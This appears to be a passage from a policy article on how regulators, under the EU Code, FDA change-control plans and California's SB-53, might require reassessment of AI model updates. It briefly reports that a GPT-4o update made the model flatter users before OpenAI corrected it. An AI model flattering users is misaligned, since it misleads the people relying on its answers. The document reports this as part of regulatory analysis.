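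The study has stronger evidence that gains from updates can add up. On average, updated models improved on their first releases by 10.2% on graduate-level questions and by 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. A risk assessment from the first release could therefore underestimate what the model can do after updates.

### Proportional reassessment and its costs

The Future Society proposes that new capabilities, features and platforms require a comprehensive assessment, while minor improvements need a simple one or none. It compares this with aircraft and medical devices, which manufacturers have to retest after significant changes. It also expects businesses to adopt AI more readily if they can trust that updates are safe.

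The main objection to a rule that covers so many updates is the time it would take to comply. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If 61.1% of the entries had each required an assessment, the five developers in the study would have faced about 87 assessments in 16 months, or slightly more than one per developer every month. Since 20 business days is about a month, they would have been assessing updates almost constantly. They could run some assessments at the same time and reuse earlier results, but the rule would still delay harmless updates.

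Delays could also harm users when a provider needs to fix something quickly. OpenAI began correcting GPT-4o's flattery on the day it recognised the problem. Waiting 20 business days would have left users with the flattering version for another month.

The Code would probably have allowed OpenAI's new system prompt and its rollback without a full assessment. Reducing flattery does not make a model's risks less acceptable, and a provider can reuse its assessment of an earlier version. A fix that requires retraining is more difficult, because training a model to resist a new jailbreak may change other behaviour, and the provider would have to judge quickly whether those changes were material. With the AI Office's agreement, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it still has to complete the assessment first.

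Proportional rules also depend on sorting updates correctly before anyone has tested them thoroughly. OpenAI regarded its April 2025 update as subtle, and Anthropic's engineers saw the load-balancing change that misrouted Claude requests as routine. The Code partly addresses this by requiring quick, often automated evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, but these can reveal an unexpected change only if they measure the affected behaviour.

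### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, it might use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays, provided that the program's accuracy stays above an agreed level.

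The EU has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial modifications. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

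Advance approval would be harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use, than for a program that only reads X-rays and has a measurable accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably limit in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. A provider could still get approval for a test procedure, such as a fixed set of evaluations that every update must pass, without predicting the results.

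California leaves more of the decision to developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53) requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has been substantially modified. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a single framework can address both sets of rules. It draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on the California law.
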